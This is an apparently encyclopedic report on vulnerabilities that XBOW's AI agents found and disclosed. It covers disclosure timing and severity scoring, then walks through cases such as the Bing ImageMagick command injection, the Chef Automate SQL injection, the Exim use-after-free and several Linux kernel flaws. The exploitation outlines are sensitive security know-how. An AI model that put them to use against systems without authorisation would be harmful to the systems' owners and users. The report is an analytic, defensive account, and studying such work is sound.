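# Software vulnerabilities publicly disclosed by XBOW

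## XBOW's public record and how a flaw gets disclosed

XBOW is a security company that builds AI agents to find software flaws and prove they are real. An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with ordinary software tools, using the result of each step to decide what to try next. Companies pay XBOW to attack their systems this way before criminals do. Its founder, Oege de Moor, announced a $75 million funding round on XBOW's blog. Since 2024, the company has also published flaws it found in open-source projects and in products from Microsoft, Google, Palo Alto Networks, Akamai and others.

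Outsiders have a hard time checking most of what security companies claim about their AI. A published flaw is easier to check, because someone outside the company usually had to reproduce it and change their code. Its strength as evidence depends on how flaws become public and which ones never do.

### From private report to public notice

People who find security flaws in widely used programs usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they report the flaw privately and publish it once the maintainer has had time to fix it. Publishing immediately would show attackers how to exploit the flaw before users could install a fix, while keeping it secret would also leave users exposed and give the maintainer little reason to hurry. Many finders set a deadline. Under the *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of Trail of Bits, a security research firm, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch.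 If the vendor meets that deadline, Trail of Bits waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to update.

The private report has to contain enough detail for the maintainer to reproduce the flaw. The maintainer then writes a patch, releases a new version and publishes an advisory, which is a notice of the flaw and its fix. Advisories usually state which versions are affected, what causes the flaw and what users should do. One of the flaws XBOW found was in Label Studio, an open-source tool for labelling data. Positive Technologies, a Russian security company that keeps a database of flaws, lists every version before 1.16.0 as affected. It traces the flaw to a server address that Label Studio accepted from users without checking it. It recommends upgrading and gives some temporary measures for users who can't upgrade yet.

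Most published flaws also get a CVE, a public identifier for one known software vulnerability, so that everyone can be sure they are talking about the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the scheme and lets many vendors and projects assign numbers themselves. The year in the number is the year someone reserved or published it, which may not be the year someone found the flaw.

The CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker can reach the flaw and what it allows them to do. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 are high and 4.0 to 6.9 are medium. WhiteSource's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) breaks down the score for a flaw in numexpr, a Python library. An attacker can easily reach the flaw over a network, without an account or any action by a user, and can then read data, alter it and stop the system from working. The flaw scores 9.8 under version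 3 of the formula and 9.3 under version 4. The score doesn't account for how many people run the software, so a flaw in a hobby project can score as high as one in a mail server used across the internet.

A flaw in Crashpad, the crash handler in Google's Chrome browser, went through all these stages in about ten weeks. In the first week of August 2026, XBOW built an attack that used the flaw, and Google shipped the fix on 25 August, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). XBOW published its technical account, *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026), on 13 October, seven weeks after the fix.

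### The advisory list

The *Advisories* page on XBOW's site is the closest to a full record of the vulnerabilities XBOW has disclosed. On 29 November 2026 it had 58 entries, 54 of them with a CVE identifier. The other four, in ntopng, FOLIO, OTRS Community Edition and the Hypercube part of Crayfish, have only an identifier from GitHub or from the project itself.

The table sorts the entries by XBOW's one-line descriptions and by the year in the CVE number. A flaw with several effects counts once, under its main effect.

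| Kind of flaw | 2023–24 | 2025 | 2026 | No CVE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory error (a program reads or writes memory that it should not) | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting, or XSS (a site runs an attacker's script in a visitor's browser) | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Reading files that should be out of reach | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Running an attacker's code or commands on a server | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
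| XML external entity flaw, or XXE (an XML parser follows references to files or addresses it should not read) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Server-side request forgery, or SSRF (a server sends requests to addresses an attacker chooses) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Missing or faulty access checks | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| SQL injection (an attacker's input changes a database query) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Chrome entries with no clear cause in the description | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
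| Total | 7 | 20 | 27 | 4 | 58 |

The first row is the striking one. XBOW has no memory errors on its list before 2026, and then it has 19.

The targets changed just as sharply. The six CVEs from 2024 are in small web projects: two in 2FAuth, which stores login codes, and one each in the question-and-answer site software Scoold, WikiDocs, EDDI and ZOO-Project. The early 2025 targets were similar, with three flaws in Label Studio and three more in ZOO-Project, a server for processing geographic data. That year's targets also included better-known products such as Palo Alto Networks' GlobalProtect, Akamai CloudTest and Apache Druid. Of the 27 entries for 2026, 13 are for the Linux kernel, six for Chrome, and one each for Firefox and the mail server Exim. The other six are three in Microsoft services, two in the shop software Spree Commerce and one in Gitea, which hosts code.

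Web applications are very different targets from Linux, Chrome, Firefox and Exim. A tester can probe a web application by sending it requests and reading the responses, and the flaw is often that the application trusts input it should have checked. The other four are large programs written mostly in C or C++, which leave much of the memory management to the programmer. Skilled people have searched them for mistakes for decades.

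The numbers probably overstate the shift a little. Eight of the 13 Linux entries are in ALSA, the kernel's sound system, and three of the six Chrome entries are in WebAudio, so more than half of the 21 come from code that deals with sound. That looks more like a few productive searches in neighbouring code than 21 separate successes. The Linux kernel team also assigns CVEs to almost any fix that might matter for security. But even a much stricter count would show the change in the kind of flaw.

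The list has 16 critical, 26 high-severity and 16 medium-severity entries. Four of the 21 flaws in the harder targets are critical, compared with 12 of the other 37. This makes sense because the severity formula gives a much higher score to flaws that anyone on the internet can reach, such as those in an exposed web application. Many kernel flaws are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine.

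The ratings need to be read with care. Six entries have a severity label but no score. XBOW rates a Chrome flaw with a score of 7.5 as medium and a Spree flaw with the same score as high, perhaps because Google grades Chrome bugs on its own scale. Two Linux flaws have 9.8, the score for the worst kind of remote attack, although XBOW labels both as local privilege escalation, in which a user already on a machine gains rights beyond their own. Whoever scored them may have assumed they could be exploited over a network. XBOW also does not say which version of the scoring formula each score uses, so small differences between entries mean very little.

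### The numexpr entry

XBOW presents the list as "publicly disclosed CVEs XBOW discovered". The oldest entry, CVE-2023-39631, does not fit that description.

The flaw is in numexpr, a library that evaluates mathematical expressions supplied as text. Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631* explains that numexpr passed this text, without properly checking it, to a Python function that runs any code it receives. Wiz, a cloud security company, dates the discovery to July 2023 and points to two GitHub issues, one at numexpr and one at LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. LangChain relied on numexpr for a feature that did calculations. The CVE record followed on 1 September 2023, and the summary in GCVE's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023), from a European vulnerability database, treats the flaw as a LangChain problem. Miggo's *CVE 2023 39631* lists numexpr 2.8.5 as the first fixed version, which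 rejects text containing certain dangerous characters. LangChain released its own fix in version 0.0.308, according to GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023). Whoever opened the GitHub issues therefore deserves credit for the first report, which came the year before XBOW published anything.

*Beyond the Bands* (Muñoz, 2025) describes how XBOW's agent tested a target on HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The agent worked out that the target was running TiTiler, an open-source server that turns satellite images and similar data into map tiles. TiTiler lets users supply a small formula for combining an image's colour bands. It passes the formula to a library, rio-tiler, which passes it to numexpr. In under 12 minutes, the agent was running its own code on the server, which is called remote code execution (RCE).

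The agent did not identify the flaw as CVE-2023-39631. It considered numexpr at one point, then concluded from the error messages that it was probably dealing with a custom parser. XBOW's security team later traced the cause by hand and matched it to the existing CVE.

XBOW found that a known flaw was still open on a live server, two libraries down inside a product for making maps. Muñoz published this nearly two years after the CVE record. The server was probably running a numexpr older than 2.8.5, though Muñoz gives no version number. Finding known flaws on live servers is useful and makes up a good deal of real-world hacking, but it is different from finding a flaw that nobody knew about. If "discovered" means only the latter, the list has 57 entries at most. XBOW is candid about this in the entry, which describes the flaw as "exploited by XBOW through TiTiler's expression parser".

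### Missing entries and outside records

The list is also incomplete. By 16 November 2026, XBOW's blog had announced 14 flaws in SAP's business software that XBOW found with the security firm Onapsis. None of them was on the list two weeks later, and adding them would lengthen it by about a quarter. Of the three flaws used in the August 2026 Chrome attack, the list includes the one in Crashpad but not CVE-2026-85045, which is in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The third, in the code that reads animated WebP images, can't be matched to an entry because The Hacker News could not confirm an identifier for it.

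The list also omits some older flaws. XBOW has blogged about an XSS flaw in Salesforce's Aura components and a file-reading flaw in the WordPress plugin Ninja Tables, but neither product appears on the list. Also missing is a second flaw that the agents found in TiTiler, which let them read files from the server. The lack of a CVE could explain some of these omissions, but XBOW lists four other flaws that don't have one.

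Outside databases do not fill the gaps in XBOW's public record. GCVE credits XBOW with three flaws, in the mail synchronisation software Z-Push, GlobalProtect and Apache Druid. In June 2026 Positive Technologies listed 13 under the name "Xbow-Security", including the Label Studio ones. Even if the two sets do not overlap, they total 16 flaws, compared with 58 on XBOW's own page.

This is weak evidence against XBOW's count, because credits in such databases are incomplete and inconsistent. People who file a CVE record can omit the finder, or may write "XBOW", "Xbow-Security" or the name of an employee. Google's release notes for Chrome credit Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW, which a search by company name could easily miss. The vendor's own advisory is a better source for verifying an entry.

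### XBOW's disclosure practice

XBOW's published disclosure policy (version 1.0, dated 20 November 2026) covers flaws that outsiders find in XBOW's own systems, not flaws that XBOW finds in other organizations' software. It asks outsiders to hold off publishing until XBOW has confirmed a fix, and in any event for 90 days after the report. If a fix needs longer, XBOW promises to explain why and agree on a new date. The policy also asks people not to send "unvalidated AI-generated reports".

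XBOW does not seem to have published any policy or deadline for the flaws it reports to others, though other finders have. Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, sets a limit of 120 days in its *Disclosure Policy*. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* is the closest comparison, since Anthropic also finds flaws with AI. The company aims to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, though the timing also depends on when a patch is released.

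Where the dates are public, XBOW has behaved much as these policies would require. It published the Chrome write-up well after the fixes, and in its post on the second TiTiler flaw, XBOW (2025) said it was publishing because the software was open source and the issue "has been fixed". But XBOW has made no commitment about what it will do if a maintainer never answers or never releases a patch. A deadline puts pressure on such a maintainer and lets users know roughly how long a finder might withhold a flaw that affects them.

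Many of XBOW's finds will never reach this stage, because they come from bug bounty programmes, in which a company offers outsiders money for reports of flaws. Some programmes are open to anyone and others are private, by invitation only. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a researcher who wants to publish must follow the settings and policies of the individual programme, so the company that received the report has a large say in whether anybody else hears of it. It often has little reason to agree. If the flaw was in the company's own website, the company can repair it in one place, and its customers have nothing to install. An advisory would bring it only embarrassment, and such flaws usually get no CVE. (Microsoft's CVEs for its Bing image search are an exception.)

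XBOW was able to publish the two TiTiler cases because the vulnerable software was open source. It could describe the software in full and redact the name of the company running it. When the flaw is in code that a company wrote for itself, there may be nothing left to publish once the name is removed. The public list must therefore be skewed towards open-source projects and packaged products, and away from the private web applications that XBOW's agents attack on HackerOne.

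## Flaws in web applications and online services

Web applications mostly handle text and files from strangers, such as search terms, usernames, web addresses and uploaded pictures. They should treat all of this input as data. In each case below, part of the program instead treated it as a command to run, a file to open, an address to contact or proof that the sender had permission. The programmers had usually guarded against this in most places but missed one.

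### Input that runs as code

Cross-site scripting is possible when a site copies a visitor's input into a page without neutralising the special characters. An attacker can then supply a script as input, and the browser will run it as if it came from the site. In "reflected" cross-site scripting, the script is part of a link, and the attack works only on someone who clicks it.

The agent found a reflected flaw in GlobalProtect, the Palo Alto Networks product that lets employees connect to their company's network from outside. Muñoz (2025) explains in *Breaking the Shield* that one page sent settings to the VPN software as XML, a text format for structured data. The page normally returned a single line with no settings in it, and Muñoz admits that a human tester might well have moved on. The agent tried parameter names common in VPN products, and the page copied the value of one of them, a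 login cookie, into its response. The programmers may have thought this was harmless because the response was meant for a program, but browsers also open XML and run scripts in some of the elements it can contain. The agent then found the same mistake in a second parameter and on a second page.

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* says that CVE-2025-0133, a flaw in Palo Alto Networks' VPN portal software, affected over 2,000 hosts, but doesn't explain how XBOW counted them. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2025-0133 PAN-OS* rates the flaw low, at 2.0 out of 10. The company lowered the score from 5.1 because it knew of demonstration code but no real attacks. An attacker has to get somebody to click a link, and can't use the flaw to change the portal's settings or interrupt the service. The main danger is a phishing link that appears to lead to a customer's real VPN portal. The rating rises to medium, at 5.5,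 for customers who use Clientless VPN, which Palo Alto Networks says makes stealing login details easier.

Both figures can be right, because the count of 2,000 hosts only shows how widespread the flaw was, and on each host it was only a weak aid to phishing. Bugcrowd, another bug bounty platform, described the flaw as having "a large blast radius" and received many reports of it in a single week, probably because bounty hunters could report it separately to every company that ran the product.

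Palo Alto Networks first released a filter that blocked requests resembling the attack. When XBOW tested it, the agent took only minutes to find a version of the attack that got through. Muñoz published the details on 24 June 2025, when patches were out for various versions of the software but XBOW was still waiting for a better filter. Customers who relied on the filter alone were probably still exposed. The company has since replaced its recommended set of filters twice to catch more variants. Its advisory still lists no fixed version for Prisma Access and Cloud NGFW, two cloud products that depend on the filters. Neutralising the input before it goes into the page stops every form of the attack, including those the filters miss.

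SQL injection is much the same mistake with a database. Programs write database queries in a language called SQL. If a program builds a query by pasting in a user's text, the text can change what the query does. The usual fix is to send the query and the user's values to the database separately, so that the database never reads a value as part of the query.

Z-Push, which synchronises mail with phones, inserted the username from the login request directly into a database query. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-8264* (2025), an attacker could read and possibly change or delete data in a connected database. The flaw affects only installations that use a particular mail setup and look up sender details in a database. Version 2.7.6 fixes it, and administrators can also avoid it by changing the lookup setting.

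XBOW's attack on Chef Automate, which companies use to manage large numbers of servers, exploited two mistakes. *Cooking an SQL Injection Vulnerability in Chef Automate* (Gil, 2025) reports that the agent was attacking a bug bounty target and couldn't access most pages. It then tried a default access token for Chef's data collection service. The token wasn't in any of the target's files, but it was in a few public GitHub repositories, and the language model had memorised it. The token gave the agent access to a search page where users could filter compliance profiles. Chef handled the filter's values safely but pasted its type into an SQL query. This let an attacker inject SQL through the type, which a programmer could easily have assumed would always come from a fixed menu.

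XBOW's staff later realised that the fault was in Chef Automate itself and reported it to the vendor, Progress, which fixed it in version 4.13.295. GCVE (2025) lists two severity scores for the flaw. Progress scored it 9.8 on the basis that an attacker needs no account, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 8.8 on the basis that an attacker needs a low-level one. Progress's score seems better justified, since anyone can look up the token on GitHub.

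XBOW also waited less time before publishing details here than it did with Chrome. Gil's post, which included the token and a working attack, came out on 30 September 2025, one day after the CVE record. GCVE's page includes a report of successful exploitation from 27 October, and decoy servers run by the Shadowserver Foundation, a security non-profit, detected attempts from 14 November. The attackers may have worked from the patch instead of the post. Still, Trail of Bits' 30-day wait is meant for this situation, and XBOW would have met that standard only if Progress had released the fix well before publishing the CVE record.

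### Input that picks a file or an address

Many programs build a file's location from user input, such as a document's name. In path traversal, an attacker sends a name that leads out of the intended folder, and the program opens a file it was never meant to share. That file might contain passwords or keys to other systems. To prevent this, the program should work out the final location before opening the file and refuse anything outside the permitted folder.

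XBOW's advisory list, *From Discovery to Disclosure*, includes two flaws in ZOO-Project that exposed files on the server. One was in an example service called "Echo", which let visitors download any file from the server by controlling the settings for cached files. XBOW wrote about it on 20 December 2024. The other was in a service that converts map images. It accepted VRT, a format in which a small text file points to image data stored elsewhere, so an attacker could point it at the server's own files. Neither attack required an account. In Label Studio, a logged-in user could access files through the export tool, which relied on the image locations entered in the data. All three flaws score 8.7.

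Several file formats, including VRT, can refer to other files, and XML is the best known. An XML document can define an entity, a shorthand for content stored in a file or at a web address. If an application's parser fetches that content for a document supplied by an attacker, the application has an XML external entity flaw.

Akamai CloudTest, which tests how websites cope with heavy traffic, had this flaw in services that accept messages in SOAP, an older XML-based way for programs to communicate. In *CVE-2025-49493*, Jurado (2025) reports that the agent made a CloudTest server contact a machine XBOW controlled, then reveal a system file that lists user accounts. Most neighbouring services had the same flaw. Akamai fixed every service at once by turning off the part of XML in which documents make these definitions.

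Jurado calls the flaw "critical", but XBOW's own list rates it medium, at 5.8. CrowdSec, a company that pools attack data from its users, reports in *CloudTest* (2025) that it began tracking the flaw on 16 July 2025, about two weeks after Jurado's post, and counted 116 internet addresses involved in attempts to exploit it. If Akamai had already fixed every installation, as Jurado reports, these attempts came too late to succeed.

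In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server send requests of the attacker's choosing. The server can often reach internal systems that the attacker can't, and those systems may accept its requests without requiring a password. The Label Studio flaw with the unchecked server address was an example.

Apache Druid, a database for analysing large amounts of data, has a management proxy that passes requests from its web console to other machines in the system. Apache's *Server-Side Request Forgery and Cross-Site Scripting* explains that a specially written address could redirect such a request to any server. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting org.apache.druid:druid-server package* (2025) traces the flaw to the function that joins the parts of the forwarded address. The code seems to have assumed that the part supplied by the user could affect only the end of the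 address, but it could also change which machine the address pointed to. An attacker's server could then send back a script that the browser would treat as coming from Druid.

An attacker needed a login, which helps explain the medium severity score of 5.8. But the flaw affected all versions before the fixes in 31.0.2 and 32.0.1, and Druid enables the proxy by default. Administrators who can't upgrade can switch the proxy off, but they lose some console features.

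XBOW's *CVE-2025-27888* describes how the agent found the flaw. It first tried parts of Druid that had had similar flaws in the past, without success, mostly because the target hadn't set them up. It then guessed that the console might have a proxy and tried the obvious name for one. The resulting error confirmed that the proxy existed. Knowledge of old flaws gave the agent a sense of what to look for, but the new flaw was in a different part of Druid.

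### Input that gets past an access check

Access control determines who may see or change what. It can fail even when every check is in place, if the program checks one resource and then serves another.

Scoold, which runs question-and-answer sites, had a flaw in how it checked web addresses. XBOW traces the flaw to code that checked each address exactly as it arrived, while the rest of the application first converted it to a standard form. An attacker could therefore write the settings page's address in an unusual way that the check failed to recognise, and the application would still serve the page. *CVE-2024-50334* (2024), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that the attacker could then read the site's settings without logging in. The page also accepted new settings in HOCON, a format that can include other files, so the attacker could read files from the server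 too. The flaw can be fixed by checking the same standardised address that the application uses.

Scoold's developers responded quickly and fixed the flaw in version 1.64.0. The notice came out on 29 October 2024, and CrowdSec's *Scoold* (2024) first recorded attempts to exploit the flaw nearly nine months later, on 21 July 2025. Attackers evidently expect to find old versions still running, even of fairly obscure software.

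The two flaws in Spree Commerce, which runs online shops, are simpler. In both, Spree failed to check that an address belonged to the person requesting it, an error known as an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). One flaw let anyone fetch the addresses of customers who had ordered as guests, without logging in. The other let a logged-in customer who was changing an order see somebody else's address by entering its identifier. The fix is to search only the records that the user is entitled to see. XBOW's list scores the guest flaw 7.5 and the other 6.5.

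IDORs are hard for automated tools to detect because the requests contain no unusual characters and cause no errors, and the server's reply looks normal. To spot the flaw, a tester has to understand that this customer should not be able to see that address.

### The Bing flaws

XBOW's most serious published finding in an online service was in Bing's reverse image search, which finds pictures similar to one that a user uploads or links to. XBOW's *A Shell Is Worth a Thousand Images* gives the full account. The agent had no access to Microsoft's source code.

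The agent gave Bing the address of a file on a machine that XBOW controlled. One of Bing's servers fetched the file and then returned a generic error. The feature is meant to fetch pictures, so the request alone was at best a weak form of server-side request forgery, where the attacker can cause a request but never sees the reply. Many reviewers would have closed such a report. The error was a better clue because it suggested that something had gone wrong while Bing was processing the file.

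The agent first suspected an XML external entity flaw. Bing quickly rejected most files that weren't pictures, but files in SVG, a picture format written in XML, got further and produced errors typical of an XML parser. XBOW's machine received no further requests, as it would have if the parser had been following external references. But when the agent put an ordinary link to another picture inside an SVG file, a request arrived. The parser therefore didn't have the suspected flaw, and some later program that drew the picture was following links.

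The agent then had to identify that program without seeing what it drew. After one test, Bing redirected the agent to a search for a red colour palette, so the program must have produced a picture that Bing could recognise. The agent used such redirects, along with errors and incoming requests, to work out which special picture features were available. The results fitted ImageMagick, a widely used set of tools for converting pictures, or something compatible with it. One promising feature drew commands as plain text instead of running them, so the agent dropped it.

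ImageMagick can convert some formats only by starting another program, called a delegate, and it may do this by passing a command to the operating system. After dozens of experiments, the agent found a way to make the converter treat part of an image link as a command. This command injection gave the agent remote code execution. The command ran as root on Linux machines and as SYSTEM on Windows machines, both of which have full control of the machine. The agent got the same result on several production servers in different parts of Microsoft's network, so the flaw was not confined to one badly configured machine. XBOW says it ran only harmless commands that read information and did not touch customer data.

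XBOW's validator, which automatically checks whether a suspected flaw is real, nearly recorded successful attacks on Bing's Windows servers as failures. It expected the kind of output that a Linux command produces, and Windows output looks different. Replies that had already arrived revealed the mistake, and the check was widened to recognise Windows output. XBOW credits this to "the investigation" and does not make clear whether a person made the change, although its account claims "no human in the loop".

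The case has two CVEs because images could reach the same unsafe converter by two routes. CVE-2026-32194 covers images that users uploaded directly, and CVE-2026-32191 covers images that Bing fetched from the web. Both have a severity score of 9.8, and they could fairly be considered one underlying fault.

Microsoft has not described its fix in the CVE records. XBOW recommends that anyone who converts strangers' pictures turn off delegates that run system commands and refuse complex formats such as SVG unless they need them. It also recommends running the converter in a sandbox with few privileges and limited network access. Such a sandbox would have helped a great deal at Bing, where the converter had complete control of its server even though shrinking a picture requires very few privileges.

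MITRE's *Microsoft Bing Images Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) and the matching GCVE record (2026) show that Microsoft published both flaws on 19 March 2026. Each record describes its flaw in one sentence and lists Bing as a service hosted only by Microsoft, so users had nothing to install. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said the next day that it knew of no exploitation. Waisman (2026) announced the discoveries on 2 April in *Three Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Software Identified Autonomously by XBOW*, but left out the technical details at Microsoft's request. The details were published in July, and Antipov (2026) covered them for a Russian security news site on 28 July in *От загрузки SVG до root за секунды*. The headline described full control of Microsoft's servers, but XBOW's finding was narrower, though still serious: it showed full control of servers that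 process images for Bing.

Waisman's announcement also included CVE-2026-21536, in the Microsoft Devices Pricing Program. That service accepted uploaded files without restricting their type, so an attacker could upload a program that the server would run. Microsoft published the flaw in its monthly security fixes for March 2026, also with a score of 9.8. The usual defence is to accept only the file types the service needs and to store them where the server will never run them.

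Waisman presents the three flaws as the first critical ones that an autonomous AI had found in Microsoft's cloud. But in its July account, XBOW says that "none of these is a new bug class". It cites ImageTragick, a set of ImageMagick flaws from 2016 that also let a picture run commands, and notes that unrestricted uploads are an even older problem. The other flaws in these web cases also belong to known classes. The agent's achievement at Bing was to keep testing an unremarkable error until it found a flaw that security engineers had known how to prevent for ten years.

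## Memory errors in Exim, Linux and Chrome

Each of the 19 memory errors on XBOW's list is only the start of an attack, and the remaining work can take much longer than finding the error did. By contrast, an attacker can usually exploit a flaw like the one in Chef Automate as soon as they know about it.

### From a memory error to a working attack

Programs written in C or C++ reserve a block of memory when they need one and release it when they have finished. Suppose a chat program reserves 20 bytes for a user's name. If it copies in a 30-byte name without checking the length, the last 10 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, an error called an out-of-bounds write.

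A use-after-free occurs when a program uses a block of memory after releasing it. Suppose a user logs out, and one part of the program releases the block that held the user's name but keeps its address. Another part then gets the same block and stores somebody's permissions in it. If the first part updates the "name", it changes the permissions.

Finding such an error mostly requires triggering it once, and testers have tools that detect it when it happens. Turning the error into an attack is harder. The stray write may change only a few bytes, and most of the data it could overwrite is useless to an attacker. The attacker has to arrange the program's memory so that something valuable sits exactly where the write lands, and a failed attempt often just crashes the program.

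Two common defences make memory errors harder to exploit. Address randomization puts a program's code and data in different places each time it starts, so an attacker often needs a second flaw that leaks an address. A sandbox limits what the attacker can do after taking over the program. For example, according to XBOW's list, CVE-2026-8524, an out-of-bounds write in Chrome's WebAudio code, lets an attacker run code "inside the Chrome sandbox". The attacker would need at least one more flaw to reach the rest of the computer.

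*Re* (Alsawaf, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, gives a rough idea of how few memory errors get that far. Alsawaf works on the Linux kernel at CIQ, which maintains a version of Linux, and had Anthropic's Claude models sort through 481 kernel CVEs published in July 2026. After the models had read the fixes, 63 still looked serious, but only nine made the final lists of important flaws, and each mattered only on particular setups. The models also rated an attack combining a kernel memory leak with a use-after-free as plausible but unproven, because an attacker would still have to arrange memory correctly and win a narrow race against the kernel. The exact numbers are uncertain because nobody repeated the work by hand.

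### The Exim flaw

XBOW found CVE-2026-45185, a flaw in the mail server Exim, while testing XBOW Native, a product in development that looks for flaws in compiled programs (Kirschbaum and Luksenberg, 2026, *Dead.Letter (CVE-2026-45185) How XBOW found an unauthenticated RCE on Exim*).

Exim lets a sender encrypt the connection and deliver a message in chunks of a stated length. It decrypts incoming data into a buffer, and when encryption ends, it releases the buffer and switches its main reading functions back to plain text. But the code that reads chunks had saved its own copy of the encrypted reading functions, and Exim didn't reset that copy. If encryption ended partway through a chunk, this code could still write one character into the released buffer. That character can damage the records Exim uses to manage its memory, which can lead to much bigger errors.

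*Re* (James, 2026), a message to the same mailing list, quotes the maintainers' notice. The notice lists versions 4.97 to 4.99.x as affected if they use GnuTLS, an encryption library, and offer both encryption and chunked delivery. Many systems based on Debian, including Ubuntu, use GnuTLS by default, so a server needs almost no special configuration to be vulnerable. Version 4.99.3 fixes the flaw.

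XBOW reported the flaw on 1 May 2026. On 5 May the maintainers replied that they already had a fix. They told the Linux distributions about it on 8 May, gave them restricted access two days later and released the fix to everyone on 12 May.

Eleven days is very short compared with the usual 90-day limit. But XBOW published its analysis on the same day as the fix, so Exim's administrators had no time to update first. The analysis included long extracts from the faulty code and outlines of two attacks on weakened versions of Exim. XBOW held back one technique because it wasn't sure that the maintainers had patched it. With Chrome, XBOW waited nearly six weeks after Google's fix of 3 September before publishing the details.

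### The contest over Exim

While waiting for the release, XBOW held a contest to turn the flaw into a working attack. One team set up XBOW Native to do it autonomously. The team competed against a researcher who had nearly ten years' experience writing exploits but had never read Exim's code before. The researcher used a language model as an assistant.

XBOW Native's team gave it three targets of increasing difficulty. The first had no address randomization. The second randomized most memory addresses but left Exim's own code and fixed data at known addresses. The third was the realistic build with the normal protections.

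XBOW Native solved the first target after about a day. The researcher thought the solution resembled a hacking competition entry, assembled from well-known techniques. XBOW Native then solved the second target by attacking Exim's own memory manager, which the researcher found more impressive. Several published attacks on Exim had done the same, so the model had probably learned from them.

Neither XBOW Native nor the researcher completed an exploit on the production build. XBOW Native did not obtain even a leaked address. The researcher obtained one late on a Thursday, with the fix due the following Tuesday, and stopped there to write the blog post.

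The assistant did much of the work in what Kirschbaum and Luksenberg call a win for "Team Human". The researcher worked out how memory needed to be arranged and had the assistant write a script of building blocks for arranging it. The assistant then produced the arrangement within minutes. When the researcher asked it to leak an address by any method, it found a method the researcher hadn't considered. It had earlier wasted some of the researcher's time by installing the wrong version of Exim, though the researcher accepts the blame for not specifying one.

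The contest therefore mainly compared two ways of using a model, rather than a person with a machine. On the production build, the model did better when an expert had done preparatory work. This was only one trial, and the researcher did not know whether the other team had given its model internet access or hints.

The flaw has a severity score of 9.8, and XBOW calls it an RCE, but XBOW Native ran code only on the two weakened targets. The maintainers' notice refers more cautiously to "potential code execution", and XBOW had shown no more than that for a normal installation. An attacker with months to spend might well get further, so the advice to upgrade immediately was sensible.

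### The Linux kernel entries

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, devices and every running program. A memory error in the kernel can let an ordinary user take over the whole machine.

CVE-2026-72018 is a flaw in a Linux feature that lets two parties exchange data by copying it directly into a shared buffer. Some machines have hardware for this, which blocks writes outside the buffer. Linux also has a software imitation of the hardware, but it lacked this check, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-72018* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws. If one party gave a position or size that didn't fit, the kernel wrote past the end of the buffer.

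The fix checks the position and size before copying and rejects anything that doesn't fit. The flaw affected kernels from 6.10 onwards, until versions 6.12.97, 6.18.40 and 7.1.5 fixed it in their respective series. It scores 7.8, assuming the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine.

The other 12 kernel entries on XBOW's list are:

| Part of the kernel | Entries | Kind of error | Score |
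|---|---|---|---|
| ALSA, the sound system | 8 | Four out-of-bounds writes, two uses after free, one block of memory released twice, one leak of memory contents | 5.5 to 7.8 |
| Network bridge, which joins networks together | 1 | Leftover kernel memory sent out over the network | 5.5 |
| VXLAN, which creates virtual networks | 1 | Use-after-free | 8.8 |
| SCTP, a protocol for carrying data between machines | 1 | Use-after-free | 9.8 |
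| X.25, an old networking protocol | 1 | Use-after-free | 9.8 |

Three of the audio flaws are in code for USB devices, and two of those involve RME and Akai equipment. XBOW labels five of the 13 kernel flaws as local privilege escalation: one in ALSA and those in VXLAN, SCTP, X.25 and the shared-buffer code.

Kernel CVEs are too common for one to be much of a distinction by itself. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reports that the kernel team published 432 of them in two days in July 2026, and that people suspect AI-assisted bug hunting was partly responsible. The importance of each flaw depends on how much an attacker could do with it, and the severity scores are a poor guide to that.

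In the X.25 flaw, the Linux kernel could free a connection's memory while one of the connection's timers was still waiting to go off. When the timer went off, it used the freed memory. The fix counts each waiting timer as a user of the connection, so the kernel keeps the memory until the timer has finished. The flaw was in every kernel version from 2.6.12, released in 2005.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-74628* (2026) gives the kernel team's reasons for scoring this flaw 9.8. A machine acting as an X.25 gateway accepts calls from other machines without checking their identity, so a remote attacker could open and close connections until a timer went off at the wrong moment. XBOW instead assumed a local attacker when it labelled the flaw.

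The X.25 flaw's score drops from 9.8 to 7.8 under the assumptions used for CVE-2026-72018, that the attacker is local and has an ordinary account. It drops to 7.0 if the attack also depends on timing that is hard to get right.

The timing may be hard to achieve, since, according to the record, the tester shortened the timer's interval to make the dangerous moment occur more often. The test showed only that the kernel used memory after it had been released, and the record contains no sign of a working attack. The claims that an attacker could read or change anything in the kernel are about what such an error might allow.

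Few machines face the remote version of the attack. Halo Security, which sells a service for finding exposed systems, notes that most modern systems don't use X.25. Red Hat's *Bug 2521423 (CVE-2026-74628)* (2026) rates the flaw medium, which seems closer to the risk for most Linux users. The 9.8 score is defensible for the operator of an exposed X.25 gateway, but it isn't comparable to the 9.8 for Bing, where XBOW actually ran commands on Microsoft's servers.

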